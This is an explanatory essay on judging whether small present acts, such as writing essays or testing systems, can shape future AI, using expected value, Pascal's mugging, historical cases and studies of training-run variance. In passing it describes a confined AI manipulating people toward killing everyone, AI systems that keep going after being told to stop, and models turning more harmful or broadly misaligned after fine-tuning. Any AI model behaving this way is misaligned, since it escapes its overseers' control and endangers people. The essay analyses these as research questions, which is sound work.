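# Weighing long causal chains from present actions to the properties of future AI systems

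## The question and the argument that every small act matters

A causal chain is a sequence of events in which each makes the next more likely. The chains discussed here begin with something a person does today, such as publishing an essay, casting a vote or changing a habit, and end in a property of a future artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as whether it tells the truth or accepts an order to stop. Some researchers think that advanced AI could determine how well the whole human future goes. If they are right, even a very faint influence on such a system might matter a great deal, and a seemingly trivial act could, by calculation, be the most valuable thing a person does all year. It is hard to know when to believe such a calculation.

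### The terms, with a small example

Suppose a nurse notices an AI system giving the wrong dose for one drug, and writes to the company that makes the system. Her letter will do good only if someone at the company reads it, that person passes it to the engineers, and the engineers correct a fault they would otherwise have left in the next version. These three steps are links in a chain. Suppose the first has a chance of one in two, the second has a chance of one in five if the first happens, and the third has a chance of one in ten if both happen. Multiplying these gives the whole chain a chance of one in a hundred.

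That one in a hundred is the letter's marginal probability, which is how much one more unit of effort changes the probability of an outcome. Other nurses may write too, and the engineers may find the fault themselves, so the baseline chance of a correction might be 60% without the letter and 61% with it. Only that increase of one percentage point is the letter's effect.

Suppose that the fault, left alone, would harm 300 patients. The stakes are the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one, which here is 300 patients spared. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Without the letter, that is 0.60 × 300 = 180 patients spared, and with it, 0.61 × 300 = 183. The letter therefore has an expected value of three patients spared, although it will almost certainly spare nobody. *The Moral Case for Long-Term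 Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the same calculation for a lottery ticket. A 1% chance of £300 has an expected value of £3, although the ticket can only pay £300 or nothing.

A small marginal probability is not suspect in itself. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of safety engineering, where designers add so many layers of protection that any single inspection hardly alters the chance of disaster, yet people praise the careful inspector. Voting has the same structure. But multiplying probability by stakes makes the two trade off exactly, which will cause trouble later. If the stakes grow a millionfold, the probability can shrink a millionfold without changing the product.

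Safe AI means advanced AI systems that do not cause a catastrophe and remain acceptable to the people who live with them. A route is a complete way the world might reach safe AI, and many people's acts contribute to it. For example, developers might test every system before release and fix the problems they find, or governments might ban the riskiest systems until somebody knows how to control them. A causal chain starts from one person's act, and it may or may not contribute to a route that has a good chance of succeeding.

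### Why AI seems to give small causes a large reach

One reason is that very few people make the relevant decisions. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect only a handful of leading companies to build powerful AI. They think companies have wide latitude in choosing an AI's character, meaning its stable dispositions, such as how honest or obedient it is. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill agreed with his interviewer that even inside the leading companies, a few people carry primary responsibility for AI character. In one documented case, Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values that Anthropic wants its AI system, Claude, to have. Anthropic states that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

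Copying is another reason a small act might matter. In a statement posted by the programmer Simon Willison in April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic explained that tens of thousands of identical servers each load the same unchanging model file. A bad habit in that file therefore turns up in every conversation at once, whereas a human adviser's bad habit misleads only her own clients. Anthropic says that because Claude talks with so many people, a nudge from it could have an outsized effect on society compared with one individual doing the same.

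The influence may also last. Greaves and colleagues point out that advanced systems may come to make important decisions for governments and other institutions, and that their code can outlive any piece of hardware because it can be copied. MacAskill and Davidson add that one generation of AI systems will help develop the next, and that choices about training data may carry over as well. Separate evidence is needed to show that any of this amounts to lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time.

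MacAskill and Davidson themselves present a serious objection to the argument. Competition may push all companies towards much the same AI character, whatever anyone decides today, and users will instruct or modify the systems to suit themselves. MacAskill and Davidson answer that these pressures still leave companies some choice. Constitutional crises are rare, for example, so companies learn little from the market about how an AI should behave in one, and an easy design choice could matter enormously when one occurs. In a discussion of their post *AI character is a big deal* on the forum LessWrong, they also conceded that the work is worth less if alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, proves very hard.

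Their answer seems reasonable for the people who write a company's specification, but it applies poorly to everyone else. If a few people decide what an AI system is like, someone they listen to can influence it in fewer steps than a stranger with a blog can. That concentration of control gives insiders leverage and may leave the stranger with less. The size of the effects at the end of a causal chain is not evidence that a given act starts the chain.

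### A pint of beer and ten quadrillion lives

Philosophers call the worry that tiny chances of vast payoffs could oblige people to do absurd things "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that one should wager on God. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) coined the term in *Pascal’s Mugging*, where a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill so many simulated people that no ordinary improbability can offset the number. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue in which Pascal gives up a wallet worth one happy day to him, because a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of 100 happy days.

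Both muggers need magic, but *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by the philosopher Dylan Balfour (2020), removes it, and this is the version relevant to AI. In a quiet pub, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal for a drink. This Pascal maximises expected utility, meaning he always picks the act with the highest expected value. He counts everyone's happiness equally, whenever they live, sets no upper limit on total value, and has no aversion to risk.

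In the mugger's story, a secret organisation will soon release a disease that kills everyone within about two years. The brewery that makes the beer on the bar also develops vaccines, and no other laboratory is close to one for this disease. Its vaccine plant is behind on its electricity bill, and the supplier will cut it off unless it pays another £2. This is the only pub that stocks the beer, so buying one more pint will save humanity.

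Pascal thinks this is ludicrous and estimates its probability. He puts the chance that the plague is real at one in a billion, and the chance that the brewery tale is true, if the plague is real, at one in a million. The chance that both are true is the product of these, one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵).

On the other side stands the future. Pascal has accepted that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years with a billion people alive at any time, which at roughly a century per life makes ten quadrillion lives. Balfour takes the estimate from real work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster. Bostrom had argued in 2013 that even a cautious count puts 10¹⁶ lives at stake, in a passage that Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes at the head of a series on how such estimates become inflated. The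 sum is then short:

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

Ten lives, in expectation, for a pint of beer.

Pascal finds a partial way out. Saving humanity from this plague would not save it from the next disaster, and he is 99% sure that some later catastrophe will end the human story early. The mugger divides by a hundred, which leaves a tenth of a life. (This is generous to Pascal, since even in the bad cases some people would live before the later catastrophe.) Taking a life as about 20,000 days, the mugger says the pint is still worth two hundred days, and Pascal buys it. The correct figure is 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, so the mugger's error understates his case and does not affect the argument.

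The story specifies that Pascal is in "the only pub which stocks this brewery's beer" because otherwise somebody else would probably buy the pint that keeps the brewery open, and his purchase would make no difference. But Pascal carelessly puts a single probability on at least four claims: that the brewery makes vaccines, that nobody else will have one in time, that £2 is the whole shortfall, and that no other customer will supply it. If he had given each claim one chance in a thousand, given the ones before, their combined probability would have been one in a trillion, and the pint, after the 99% deduction, would have been worth about three minutes of life. That might still justify buying a cheap drink. The mugger could also always promise a bigger future, since Greaves and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of settling other solar systems vastly increases the expected number of future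 people. Careful estimates can therefore shrink the answer enormously without settling whether a person should act on it.

### From one pint to every act

After getting his beer, the mugger tells Pascal that he will now be mugged at every waking moment, even with no mugger present. "Every action carries with it some risk of destroying humanity", he explains, including every step, every sentence and every disturbed mote of dust. Pascal bought the beer because it had an infinitesimal chance of averting extinction, so to be consistent he must judge all his other acts in the same way. Since the future is so large, differences in these minute risks will nearly always outweigh the acts' effects on the people around him. Pascal protests that the far-fetched stories on either side of a choice must balance out. The mugger answers that they are unlikely to balance exactly, and that the smallest difference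 is enough to decide the choice.

The mugger tells Pascal that an act that seems kind may be among the worst available, and that he might even have to commit murder if that had the highest expected utility. The only way out he mentions, as a joke, is to stop maximising expected utility. Balfour ends the dialogue with Pascal fleeing to church. The dialogue is meant to raise a problem for people who maximise, not to advise them to buy the pint. Later writers have proposed remedies. For example, *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) would let Pascal discount the promised reward where refusing might lead to many equally remote rewards that nobody has pointed out to him.

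Respectable proposals use the same arithmetic. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants would cut the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001%. With 100 trillion expected future people at stake, a £10,000 donation would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The donor's own share of that reduction is one chance in ten billion, which is much larger than Pascal's one in a quadrillion but still too small to picture. Better evidence for the probability could set the grant apart from the mugger's pint. A funder can ask what the grantees will do, whether similar work has succeeded before, and who would use the results, while Pascal has only the mugger's word. But the 0.001% is itself a supposition, and it needs evidence just as the mugger's story does.

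### Two ways to spend a free month

A person who has one month free and wants to help bring about safe AI faces the same problem. She could write public essays that portray well-behaved AI systems, hoping that later models learn from them. This hope has some basis, because companies train language models on vast quantities of human writing. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects the constitution and discussion of it to spread through the training data of later models, including those of other companies. But many people discuss the constitution, and Anthropic, which wrote it, trains models on it, whereas a newcomer's essays have neither advantage.

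Or she could independently test a system already in use, for instance by checking whether it stops when told to in the middle of a long task, and give the results to a developer who could act on them this year. This test option is also a causal chain, and it can fail at any link. The test may be poorly designed, the developer may already know the answer, or nobody may read the report.

If two options aim at the same outcome, the ten quadrillion lives count equally for both, so the choice depends on which option changes the probability more, and in the right direction. An essay with one chance in a trillion of averting catastrophe would have a much higher expected value than an afternoon in the garden, but only a thousandth of the expected value of a test with one chance in a billion.

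To find out which she has, she can first write out each chain link by link and compare it with recorded cases in which small acts had large results. Next she should set apart the effects whose direction she can predict with better than even odds, because a bare possibility gives her no reason to prefer one act to another. She can then estimate the probability of each link and look for evidence on whether published text reaches trained models and whether its influence survives later training. An effect that gets through might still do harm, so she also needs to check whether it is good or bad on balance. If a tiny chance of a vast benefit remains, she has to decide how much it should count. Only then can she compare it with more probable routes to safe AI and divide her month between them.

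## Writing the chain out, with recorded cases

Nobody can check the claim "My essays might make future AI systems kinder" because it leaves out the steps between the essays and the systems. To write the chain out, a person first names the act, precisely enough that a stranger could tell whether she had done it. She then names the observable property of an AI system that she expects to change, and the outcome that depends on it. She lists every event that has to happen between the act and the change in that property, noting for each one who must do what and what would have happened anyway.

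"Kinder" is too loose to observe, so suppose the person with a free month cares about whether an AI system stops when a user tells it to in the middle of a long task. Her essays would portray systems that do stop. This is the essay option, link by link:

| Link | Who must do what | What would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The essays appear online. | She writes them and puts them where web crawlers (programs that copy pages in bulk) can reach them. | The web would still hold a great deal of writing about AI, some of it about well-behaved systems. |
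| 2. They enter a later model's training data. | A developer's staff collect the pages, and their filters keep them. | Other pages would fill the space. |
| 3. The model comes to expect AI systems to stop when told. | Nobody acts here. The training process has to extract this pattern from a few pages among a vast number. | The model would form some expectation from everything else people have written about AI. |
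| 4. The expectation survives later training. | The developer's staff, who go on to train the model to behave as they want, leave it in place. | That later training might teach the model to stop without any help from the essays. |
| 5. The model stops more often when told. | Nobody acts here either. The model's conduct has to follow its expectation. | The developer might have corrected the behaviour directly. |
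| 6. Stopping averts a serious harm. | A user notices the danger and gives the order in time. | Somebody might have shut the system down by other means. |

The test option can aim at the same property:

| Link | Who must do what | What would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test shows that a current system sometimes carries on. | She designs a sound test and gets access to the system. | The developer's own staff might find the fault, or might already know of it. |
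| 2. The developer accepts the finding. | Somebody with authority over the system reads her report and reproduces the result. | Users' complaints might have brought the fault to light. |
| 3. The system stops more often when told. | Engineers change it. | The next version might have behaved better anyway. |
| 4. Stopping averts a serious harm. | A user notices the danger and gives the order in time. | Somebody might have shut the system down by other means. |

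People usually forget the right-hand column, but an act can succeed at every link and still change nothing. The middle column shows that, for most of the test chain, she could write to someone before she starts. She can ask the developer whether it already knows about the fault and whether anyone would look at her results. She has nobody to ask about links 3 and 5 of the essay chain, so she would need experiments.

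The number of links alone is little evidence of how probable a chain is, because the same chain can be divided into three links or ten. The last rows of the two tables also don't show that the test changes a system in use this year, whereas the essays would change a later and perhaps more powerful one, in which a failure to stop could do more damage. The test would affect later systems too only if the developer kept it and ran it on each new model, which adds another link.

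The essays might also have an effect without entering any training data, if an engineer at an AI developer read one and changed her mind about something. That is a separate chain and needs its own table. Otherwise, someone defending the essays can easily respond to criticism of one chain by switching to the other.

### How the AI assistant got its character

The essay option has something close to a precedent. In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* how they had made a general-purpose assistant at Anthropic. They wanted it to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", words they chose partly because they were easy to remember. After its initial training, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. To turn one into an assistant, they put a 4,600-word prompt before each user's question. The prompt consisted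 of 14 fictional conversations between a person and an obliging AI, and the model continued in the same manner.

Two of the researchers had written the conversations ad hoc, before the team had built any tests to judge the results. None of the conversations showed the AI refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt had given them. They also trained a model to behave as though the prompt were there when it was not, a technique they called context distillation. The researchers therefore documented and measured the first link in the chain, in which a short piece of fiction changed how an AI system behaved.

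The next link is documented in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which calls the 2021 work "step zero" and the new work "step one". jareddk also posted the prompt online, as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, along with the instructions for the people hired to chat with the model. The instructions began by telling them that the project was confidential.

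The link from Anthropic's assistant to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is less certain. The order of events is documented, and OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, used Anthropic's three words and credited the source. But the borrowed phrase does not show that ChatGPT would have been different without it. Askell and colleagues noted that other researchers had already used human feedback to make models write better summaries. Hobbyists had also reached the basic idea. One player of AI Dungeon, a text game built on an earlier language model, recalls setting up a conversation between a human and a friendly, very helpful AI in the summer of 2020. Something like the assistant would probably have appeared anyway, and we can only guess how far its particular traits go back to those 14 conversations.

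After ChatGPT's release, people posted its answers online and journalists wrote about it. Developers trained later models on text from the web, which very likely included some of this writing. The claim that it shaped those models' character is contested. The best-known source for that claim is *the void* (2025), an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist. The essay argues that the assistant began as a very thin description, and that later models filled the gaps partly from what people had written about earlier ones. Replying to readers, nostalgebraist proposed that most, perhaps all, of the assistant's noticeable qualities either came from early human choices, some of them thoughtless, or arose as models supplied details that nobody had specified. The essay is more an interpretation than a history, and nostalgebraist warned that some factual details came from memory.

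There is a little evidence for it. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) cites work by Templeton and colleagues, who examined Claude 3 Sonnet's internal features while asking it about itself. The questions activated features connected with robots, consciousness, moral agency and entrapment. Anthropic probably didn't intend the association with entrapment, so the model may well have absorbed it from writing about AI. But people had written about trapped robots long before ChatGPT, and we can't tell from this finding whether the association came from old science fiction or recent transcripts.

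Some readers of *the void* rejected the last link. One argued that discussion of badly behaved AI might make a bad character slightly more likely at the start, but that later training has a much stronger effect and would override the difference. Another replied that many characters could behave well throughout that training, and that the earlier text might affect which of them a developer ends up with. Experiments might settle this disagreement, but historical cases cannot.

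A newcomer's essays depend on a conjectured part of the chain, in which text from strangers reaches a model through the open web and affects its character. The documented part begins with two employees whose company gave their words directly to its own model.

### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

In the second recorded case, much of the influence came through personal contact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, first advocated hastening the arrival of superhuman AI and later became known for warning against it. According to *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025), he inspired one of the founders of DeepMind, the AI company now owned by Google, and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. *The end is nigh*, in The Spectator, makes the more guarded claim that Yudkowsky "played a role" in introducing the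 founders to their first funder.

A second branch leads to OpenAI. Hagey describes conversations between Thiel and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, about DeepMind's progress. In a tweet of 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work). He added that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

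Written as a list, the chain looks like this:

1. Yudkowsky writes and talks about superhuman AI, and a future founder of DeepMind takes up the idea.
2. Yudkowsky helps DeepMind's founders reach Thiel.
3. Thiel invests, and DeepMind makes progress.
4. Thiel and Altman discuss that progress.
5. Altman and others found OpenAI.

Altman's word carries weight at the last link because he is describing his own decision, but it deserves some discount because his tweet was a retort as well as a tribute. It told Yudkowsky, who fears AGI, that he had done more than anyone to speed it up. Yudkowsky had recently been criticising Altman and others in the industry in public, and Smoking Robot presents the tweet as Altman firing back.

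"Critical" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because several causes can each be critical to the same event, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. Hagey traces part of Altman's interest in ambitious technology to Thiel's complaint that technological progress had stagnated, which had nothing to do with warnings about AI. Altman also needed people, and Fortune (2025) describes how he pursued the researcher Ilya Sutskever and persuaded him to join. If losing any one of Yudkowsky, Thiel and Sutskever would have made OpenAI fail, then crediting each of them with the whole company counts it three times. A person who estimates the value of her own act from stories like these can easily take full credit for something that several other people have also claimed in full.

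One detail does support the view that the introduction had a large effect. Fortune reports Altman's recollection that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him. When hardly anyone will fund an idea, an introduction to one willing investor may have no substitute. The same introduction would matter much less today, when investors go looking for AI companies. The right-hand column therefore has to describe the world at the time of the act, since a chain that worked then may not work once the field is crowded.

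People also oversimplify such chains when they retell them. One account listed an investor beside Thiel as a funder of DeepMind, but the investor pointed out that his fund had joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. The chain also stops at two companies, one step short of any property of an AI system. Extending it to one would require showing that these companies' systems behave differently from those that other companies would have built in their place. Whether founding the two companies was good on balance is a separate question.

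### From concern for animals to the values of AI

Some chains rest on argument alone. *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (Anthis, 2018) centres on the moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare people take into account. Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute to study how that circle grows, tentatively prefers expanding it to working on AI alignment. He worries that a powerful future civilisation may use huge numbers of beings that can suffer but that nobody cares about. His example is a sophisticated computer program that mines asteroids and has no face to arouse sympathy.

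Laid out as links, his argument runs as follows:

1. Advocates persuade people to care more about farmed animals.
2. That concern spreads to other neglected beings, including artificial ones.
3. The people who design or govern powerful AI come to share it.
4. They build it into the values of their systems.
5. Those values become very hard to change, and fewer beings suffer as a result.

The first link is the best supported. Anthis notes that humanity's moral circle has tended to expand, and that he never meets anyone who wants to keep a small one. People seem to hold a narrow view casually and give it up without much resistance, but a view held casually can also return. Anthis doubts that society returns to some natural level of concern after each advance. He finds lock-in fairly likely, for example because designers permanently fix an AI's values or because humanity sends out colonising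 ships too fast for later changes in attitude to reach them.

The second link is weaker, because people who care about elephants may not come to care about software. Anthis expects future people to care about charismatic animals but sees a significant chance that they will neglect small or strange minds. The third and fourth links depend on the right people changing, and a change in public opinion may not reach the few people who write a company's specification.

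A person can also check the chain backwards, by starting from the bad outcome, listing the ways it might come about, and asking in how many of them the act would have helped. If a programming error produces an AI that pursues some senseless goal, its designers' compassion makes no difference, as Anthis grants. If careful designers build an AI that helps people think their values through, moral concern might widen without the advocates. The act matters only in the remaining cases, where the AI does what its designers want and what they want depends on how far moral concern had already spread. Anthis thinks these cases are common enough to justify the work. He acknowledges that such judgements rest mostly on intuition, and that a reader could accept his list of considerations and reach the opposite conclusion.

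He also concedes that technical research is probably easier than changing society, which he considers the best argument against his position. In 2018 hardly anybody had tried to expand the moral circle for the sake of the far future, so there was no track record. Anthis and Paez later argued for the strategy in an academic journal article, *Moral circle expansion* (2021).

Concern for animals might also reach AI systems more directly, through the text they learn from. If so, advocates' writing could influence models without first persuading any designer. In a mock dialogue beneath *the void*, nostalgebraist imagined developers noticing that their assistant now cared about animal welfare and being unable to explain why. The dialogue was a joke, so it isn't evidence that this happens. Researchers could look for such an influence by asking successive models the same questions about animals,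 although they would still have to work out which writing was responsible.

### The acts that left no record

People tell the stories of Anthropic's prompt and Yudkowsky's introduction because of what came afterwards. If ChatGPT had failed and DeepMind had run out of money, few people would have looked into how either began. This makes recorded chains a poor guide to what a similar act would achieve.

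Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand people wrote online about superhuman AI in the early 2000s, and that one of them helped to bring about a major company. A historian who traces the company's origins will always find an influential writer. She has no reason to look at the other 999, who left only some dead links and a few old forum accounts. But someone deciding whether to write needs to count all thousand, which gives a success rate of one in a thousand.

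Anthis comes close to this mistake. To show that social change can take little money, he cites small groups of advocates who organised revolutions in Egypt, Serbia and Turkey with relatively little funding. He immediately adds that the argument is not a strong one, because many social changes took a lot of resources and many technologies took few. Examples of small groups that organised and failed would weaken it further.

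The remedy is to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out, or at least to include some failures on purpose. The Sentience Institute's early study of the British antislavery movement started from a success and examined how the campaigners had achieved it. By contrast, its early study of nuclear power compared countries that took up the technology enthusiastically, such as France, with others that did not, such as the United States. Such a comparison can show that a supposed cause of success was also present in the failures.

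Recorded chains are still worth reading because they prove that a certain kind of link can hold and suggest where to look for the people a chain depends on. In both cases above, someone close to a decision acted on it directly.

To assess her own month, the person needs to count attempts as well as successes. Some people already write hopeful material about AI to get it into training data, but she would struggle to find out how many have tried and whether any model behaves differently as a result. For the test, she can ask the developer how many reports from outsiders it received last year and how many led it to change something.

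## Separating predictable effects from unpredictable ones

A tiny difference in how a pinball player strikes the ball can send it to the other side of the table, but the player can't use this to aim, because nobody can work out where the ball will go after a few bounces. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that a machine of any intelligence would face the same limit, because a small uncertainty about the ball's start soon becomes a large one. A railway signalman can also cause a large effect with a small movement, but he can predict it. When he moves a lever a few inches to send a train to another city, he knows which city it will go to.

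Both systems have high sensitivity, meaning that a small change in conditions greatly alters the outcome, whether or not anyone can foresee how. Only the signalman's lever has a predictable effect, one whose direction a person can foresee with better than even odds from the evidence available before acting. People who defend long causal chains often stress how much small things matter, which is a claim about sensitivity, but they need a predictable effect to choose an act.

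In some accounts of superintelligence, a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events too intricate for humans to follow that ends with the AI able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such arguments ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic. Someone who expects a blog post to produce one particular trait in AI systems ten years later faces the same difficulty and is much less intelligent than the imagined AI.

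### Changing the outcome without improving it

When a person compares two acts, *a* and *b*, only the differences between them matter:

EV(*a*) − EV(*b*) = Σₒ [P(*o* | *a*) − P(*o* | *b*)] × V(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if she does *a*, given what she knows beforehand, and V(*o*) is the value of that outcome. She multiplies the difference her choice makes to each outcome's probability by that outcome's value, then adds up the results. An outcome that is equally probable either way adds nothing to the total, however valuable it is.

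Suppose someone is deciding whether to act, and the outcome will be either good, worth 100, or bad, worth 0. Imagine a hundred equally likely ways the world might be. If she does nothing, 50 of them end well. If she acts, 25 of those end badly instead, and 25 that would have ended badly end well. Her act changes the outcome in half of the cases but gives her no reason to act, because 50 still end well and the difference in expected value is (0.50 − 0.50) × 100 = 0.

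If the act turned 26 cases from bad to good and 24 from good to bad, 52 would end well and the act would be worth 2. In general, if an act changes the outcome in a share *s* of cases, and a share *q* of those changes are for the better, it raises the probability of the good outcome by

*s* × (2*q* − 1)

The first factor is sensitivity, and the second is how consistently the changes go in one direction. When *q* = 0.5, the product is zero for any *s*. An act that changed two cases in a hundred, always for the better, would be worth as much as the one that changed fifty.

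The expected net effect is zero only if her act is expected to spoil as many cases as it rescues, and randomness doesn't guarantee that. When most cases would have ended well anyway, random changes tend to make things worse overall. Suppose 90 of the 100 cases would have ended well without her, and her act reverses half of the good endings and half of the bad ones. It spoils 45 cases and rescues 5, leaving 50 good endings instead of 90.

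### Changing one weight in a neural network

Any effect of the essay option has to pass through the training of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on example data. *The Butterfly Effect*, a paper by Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured how sensitive this process is.

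In one experiment, researchers trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly altered the weights of one copy. They then finished training both on the same examples in the same order, with all other random choices the same, so any difference between the finished networks had to come from the alteration. One kind of alteration imitated a single extra training step on a handful of examples. Of their tests, this is the closest to adding a few pages to the training data.

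To compare the finished networks, they gradually blended one network's weights into the other's and measured how much the error rose along the way. A very small rise means the two networks have reached much the same solution, while a large one means they have reached different solutions.

In a small network that learned to recognise images, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when the researchers made them 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the network's starting weights still produced a barrier. More cautious training settings and a wider, shallower network reduced the early instability but did not remove it. The name "butterfly effect", which comes from the study of chaos, fits only loosely because the networks did not drift apart at the exponential rate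 that a simple chaotic model would predict.

Networks that had already learned one task were orders of magnitude more stable when trained on another, with exceptions. Altıntaş and colleagues took copies of BERT, an older language model, from different points in its initial training and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on narrower tasks. On two of these tasks, the copies with the most initial training were the least stable. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that BERT had adapted too closely to its original data and become brittle. They also fine-tuned OLMo, a larger and more modern language model, on school mathematics problems, and it too became less stable with longer initial training.

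If changing one weight can send a network to a different solution, perhaps a page of text seen early enough in training could too, whether it came from an essay or a recipe. In the experiments, early divergence came mainly from the state of the young network, and it occurred whether the researchers pushed the weights in a direction that training would favour or in a random one. This is evidence that *s* is large at the start of training, but not that *q* differs from one half.

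### Sixty thousand trainings of the same network

Two different solutions may also be equally good. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image-recognition network 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. At the longest training length, the highest and lowest scores on a test of 10,000 images differed by 1.4 percentage points.

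To find out whether the highest-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The top quarter of runs on the first half did only 0.02% better than average on the second, so almost none of their advantage carried over to other images.

Jordan explains this by showing that the fully trained networks made nearly independent mistakes. One difficult image was classified correctly by 36.2% of them, and another by 60.7%. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or about 22%, of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. The runs resemble students of equal ability who miss different questions. If every network had the same chance of misclassifying a given image, and all mistakes were independent, the test scores would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.145 percentage points. The actual figure was 0.149. Subtracting the variances, which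 are the squares of these figures, leaves a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points, for real differences in quality. Jordan's more exact estimate is 0.033.

This is compatible with the later study. Jordan also confirmed an earlier finding that changing one bit in the starting weights can make runs differ as much as they usually do, although the result depended on how long he trained. Altıntaş and colleagues compared the solutions that networks reach, while Jordan compared their accuracy. A tiny early change can alter which mistakes a network makes but leave the number almost the same.

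Jordan found two exceptions. Repeated fine-tuning runs of the large version of BERT differed in underlying quality about ten times as much as runs of the smaller version. Runs also differed more on images unlike those in their training data. Among networks trained on ordinary photographs, underlying accuracy varied more than seven times as much on sketches as on photographs. The second exception is more worrying for safety, because a dangerous situation may well be unlike anything in the training data.

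### From accuracy to behaviour

Two AI systems could answer the same share of questions correctly but differ in their values, such as whether they stop when a user tells them to. Training a leading commercial model many times would be very expensive, so most of what researchers know about variation between training runs comes from smaller language models.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared fifty complete training runs, ten for each of five sizes of small model. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size, except in two runs that had gone through sudden spikes of error. But individual answers agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied half of these runs and compared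 the probabilities the models gave to each possible next word. The runs first became more alike, then diverged sharply as they learned to use context. The larger models slowly drew together again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Agreement was also worse on rare words than on common ones. Models much larger than these may therefore vary less, though perhaps not on unusual topics.

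*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines traits closer to character. The researchers fine-tuned two language models with three seeds each and scored them for 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when someone rewords the same choice. The scores varied slightly more between seeds than knowledge-test results did, and a few biases were close to zero with one seed and strong with another. But when the researchers combined the three seeds, more than two-thirds of the biases either kept the direction they had in the original models or moved too little to count.

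In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on ordinary, harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every combination, but the size of the effect varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A developer could have foreseen that fine-tuning would make the model more harmful, but not the exact share for a given seed.

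Sometimes even the direction of an effect varies between training runs. *Emergent misalignment* is a model's broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models for it and found it consistently across random seeds in only two. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of whether models' reasoning is faithful, repeated one kind of training three times, and the effect on a measure of behaviour was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher who had run only the second would have reported an effect in the opposite direction from the other two. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that had learned addition did either well or poorly on longer sums, in two distinct clusters, depending on the seed. If an AI's willingness to stop varied in the same way, which of two very different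 systems training produced could depend on chance, and an average over runs would not describe either one.

The most direct evidence on values comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They chose survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly give different answers. They built eleven sets of training examples, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The models came to favour whichever group had supplied more of the answers, and on questions the training had covered, they leaned further than the examples did. They leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions the training had not covered. Both patterns held when the researchers counted the probability a model gave to every possible answer, not only its most probable one.

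Here the content of the training data moved a model's expressed values in a predictable direction, which an arbitrary change to a single weight could not be expected to do. But Liu and colleagues chose every example and changed the mixture by tenths of the whole, whereas a newcomer's essays would be a tiny fraction of a developer's data.

### Two pictures of AI's long-term impact

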